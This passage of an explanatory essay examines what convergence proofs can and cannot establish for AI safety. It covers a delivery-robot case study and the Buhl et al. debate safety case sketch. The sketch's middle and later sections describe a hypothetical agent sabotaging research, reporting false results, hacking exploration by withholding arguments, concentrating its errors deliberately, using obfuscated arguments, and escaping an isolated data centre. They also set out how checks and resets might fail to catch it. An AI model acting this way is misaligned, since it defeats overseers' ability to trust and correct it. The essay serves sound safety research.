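The case study is a simulated delivery vehicle that takes 48 range readings as input and sets the speeds of its two wheels. It must reach its goal in at least 60 per cent of missions, hit an obstacle in no more than 10 per cent, and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. The vehicle learns with a method related to deep Q-learning that uses a second network to choose the speeds.

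| Test | Reached the goal | Average time in unsafe zones | Hit the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' 1,000 random missions | 60.2% | 15.9 | 7.6% |
| Verifiers' 500 random missions | 60.8% | 15.5 | 5.4% |
| Verifiers' 250 missions starting near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.5 | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed both random tests but failed two of the three requirements when it started near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues therefore advise going back to the third stage.

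Even the tests that were passed provide weaker evidence than they seem to. By Hoeffding's inequality, 602 successes in 1,000 missions support only the claim, at 95 per cent confidence, that the true success rate is above about 56 per cent. The requirement for unsafe zones sets a maximum for every mission, but the tests compare that maximum with an average, and many missions could be above 20 even when the average is 15.9.

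In the case study, the developers decide whether the vehicle needs more training by watching the training curves. One curve shows the cumulative number of successful missions, which keeps rising even if the success rate has stopped improving. The case study uses no convergence proof, and the tabular theorem would not apply anyway because the vehicle uses neural networks and continuous speeds.

A suitable theorem could not have replaced the test near the obstacle either. The vehicle's reward depends on its progress towards the goal, with a penalty of 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision. An optimal policy for that reward might still spend more than 20 steps in unsafe zones if the reward gained from a shortcut outweighed the penalties. The printed formula also subtracts a negative penalty, so a collision would earn 10 points. The mistake is presumably in the paper rather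 than the program, since the trained vehicle seldom collided. As with the cleaning robot, a convergence theorem would not reveal such a mistake.

### Asymptotic guarantees for frontier AI

Convergence has a much larger role in the plans of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. In 2025 its alignment team described a research programme based on asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a system will meet some specification if its training gets enough resources, such as time, network capacity and good human data. The team would combine these proofs with separate evidence that training does converge.

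The UK AI Security Institute team regards this as a middle course between experiments on today's models and full formal verification of a neural network. The experiments may provide too little evidence about more capable models, and full verification may be too hard.

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) consider an AI company that uses a somewhat superhuman AI agent for its own research. The danger is that the agent sabotages the work, for example by reporting false results. The company cannot check every answer directly, so it trains the agent through debates. In the version they have in mind, one debater breaks an answer down into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each claim is to be true. Human judgement, or a simulation of it, determines the rewards.

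The sketch makes four main claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium, in which neither could earn noticeably more by changing its policy.
2. Near any such equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. That share stays small while the agent is in use, because the company continues to train it.
4. An agent that makes so few mistakes cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

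Researchers hope to prove part of the second claim, namely that debaters near equilibrium give nearly the same answers as a debate that explores every possible argument and counterargument. Such an exhaustive debate would be far too large to run in practice. The proof would not establish whether the exhaustive debate leads to the truth, which depends partly on how reliable the human judges are.

The Q-learning theorem establishes both that Q* is the only fixed point and that training reaches it. In the debate sketch, proofs would establish that a suitable equilibrium exists and what the agent's answers would be like there, but other evidence has to show that training reaches it.

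| | What a proof covers | What needs other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning with a table | Training converges to the optimal values | The conditions held and training was long enough |
| Adaptive flight control | The modelled aircraft remains stable | The model leaves out nothing important and learning is fast enough |
| Debate sketch | A suitable equilibrium exists, and answers near it match an exhaustive debate | Training reaches it, the exhaustive debate finds the truth and mistakes do little harm |

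The evidence that training reaches the equilibrium is thin. Buhl and colleagues suggest checking that further training brings little improvement, but the greedy agent with two buttons would pass that test while always pressing the worse button. They also cite a result that a computer can efficiently find equilibria in a related class of games if the strategies fit in a table, but they call this weak evidence because debates between language models do not fit in a table.

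Their main worry is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy so that training won't reinforce it. For example, a debater might never use a good counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. Random exploration is enough for a Q-table, but it helps little in a debate because almost no random string of words is a good argument.

One proposed check is to hold the first debater fixed and train the second to beat it. If the first debater's reward hardly falls, it was probably not holding back. Like applying the Bellman operator to a finished Q-table, this tests the result of training directly. But the second debater could also avoid its best arguments, and the check would then pass even if the first had been holding back. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to obtain robust guarantees of exploration.

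### When the failures are not random

Even a successful proof would usually allow a small share of failures. The UK AI Security Institute warns that learning theory normally treats these failures as random, whereas an advanced AI system might choose where they occur.

Suppose an agent gives a million answers and at most one in a thousand is wrong. Sabotaging a project might require ten particular answers to be wrong. If errors are independent and equally likely on every answer, the chance that all ten are wrong is at most 0.001¹⁰, or 10⁻³⁰. An agent that can choose its errors could get all ten wrong and stay within the same error rate, which allows 1,000 wrong answers.

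Tabular Q-learning has no comparable problem, because the runs on which it fails have a total probability of zero.

Buhl and colleagues respond by assuming that every error does as much harm as possible and restricting what the agent can do. The agent works in an isolated data centre for a limited time, perhaps 12 hours, and sends back a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. Another version of the model checks the paper in repeated debates, and the company uses the paper only if it passes all of them. Buhl and colleagues then compare the number of bad actions that sabotage would require with the number the agent is likely to take in one session.

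That comparison depends on how the errors are spread. If the agent takes 1,000 actions in each of 1,000 sessions, an average error rate of one in a thousand allows 1,000 errors, which could be every action in a single session. Continued training is supposed to prevent this by correcting the agent during the session, so the safety case also needs evidence that the corrections come soon enough.

The approach works only where a few mistakes can do little damage, and Buhl and colleagues accept that this probably excludes the most dangerous superhuman systems. They also say that their argument "is not strong with current techniques". A known obstacle is the obfuscated argument, which contains an error that neither debater can find in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater can use such arguments to avoid losing. The sketch relies on a new form of debate that may prevent this.

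### Objections from safety engineers

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, the safety engineers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that most of the safety cases AI researchers build concentrate on whether a finished model is safe to deploy. In other industries, a safety case covers a system from early development until it is taken out of service. Engineers start by identifying hazards, then remove them or reduce the risk, and record what risk remains. Feakins, Habli and Morgan argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions made throughout its design, not because the test aircraft didn't crash.

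Feakins and colleagues do not discuss asymptotic guarantees, and their criticism applies only in part to the debate sketch. The sketch does more than test a finished model, because its argument is based on how the company trains the agent and continues training it in use. But it starts from a training method rather than from a list of hazards. It names research sabotage, malicious code and the agent's escape from the data centre as threats, and works out only research sabotage.

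They also expect the complexity of general-purpose neural networks to make formal methods difficult to apply. The study for the FAA gave a more hopeful assessment of formal methods, but it dealt with a flight controller whose desired behaviour engineers can write as equations.

None of the sources cited here replies to them directly. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) makes a similar complaint about an argument that aims to show a model is incapable of scheming. The argument does not start from hazards and the ways they could lead to harm, which the paper calls surprising. However, the paper finds that the complete safety case for a company called RobotCorp makes up for this by covering each risk pathway and adding further controls.

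A safety case of that kind could include a debate proof as evidence about the hazard that training rewards convincing falsehoods. The company would need other evidence to show that it had dealt with exploration hacking, which is a separate hazard.
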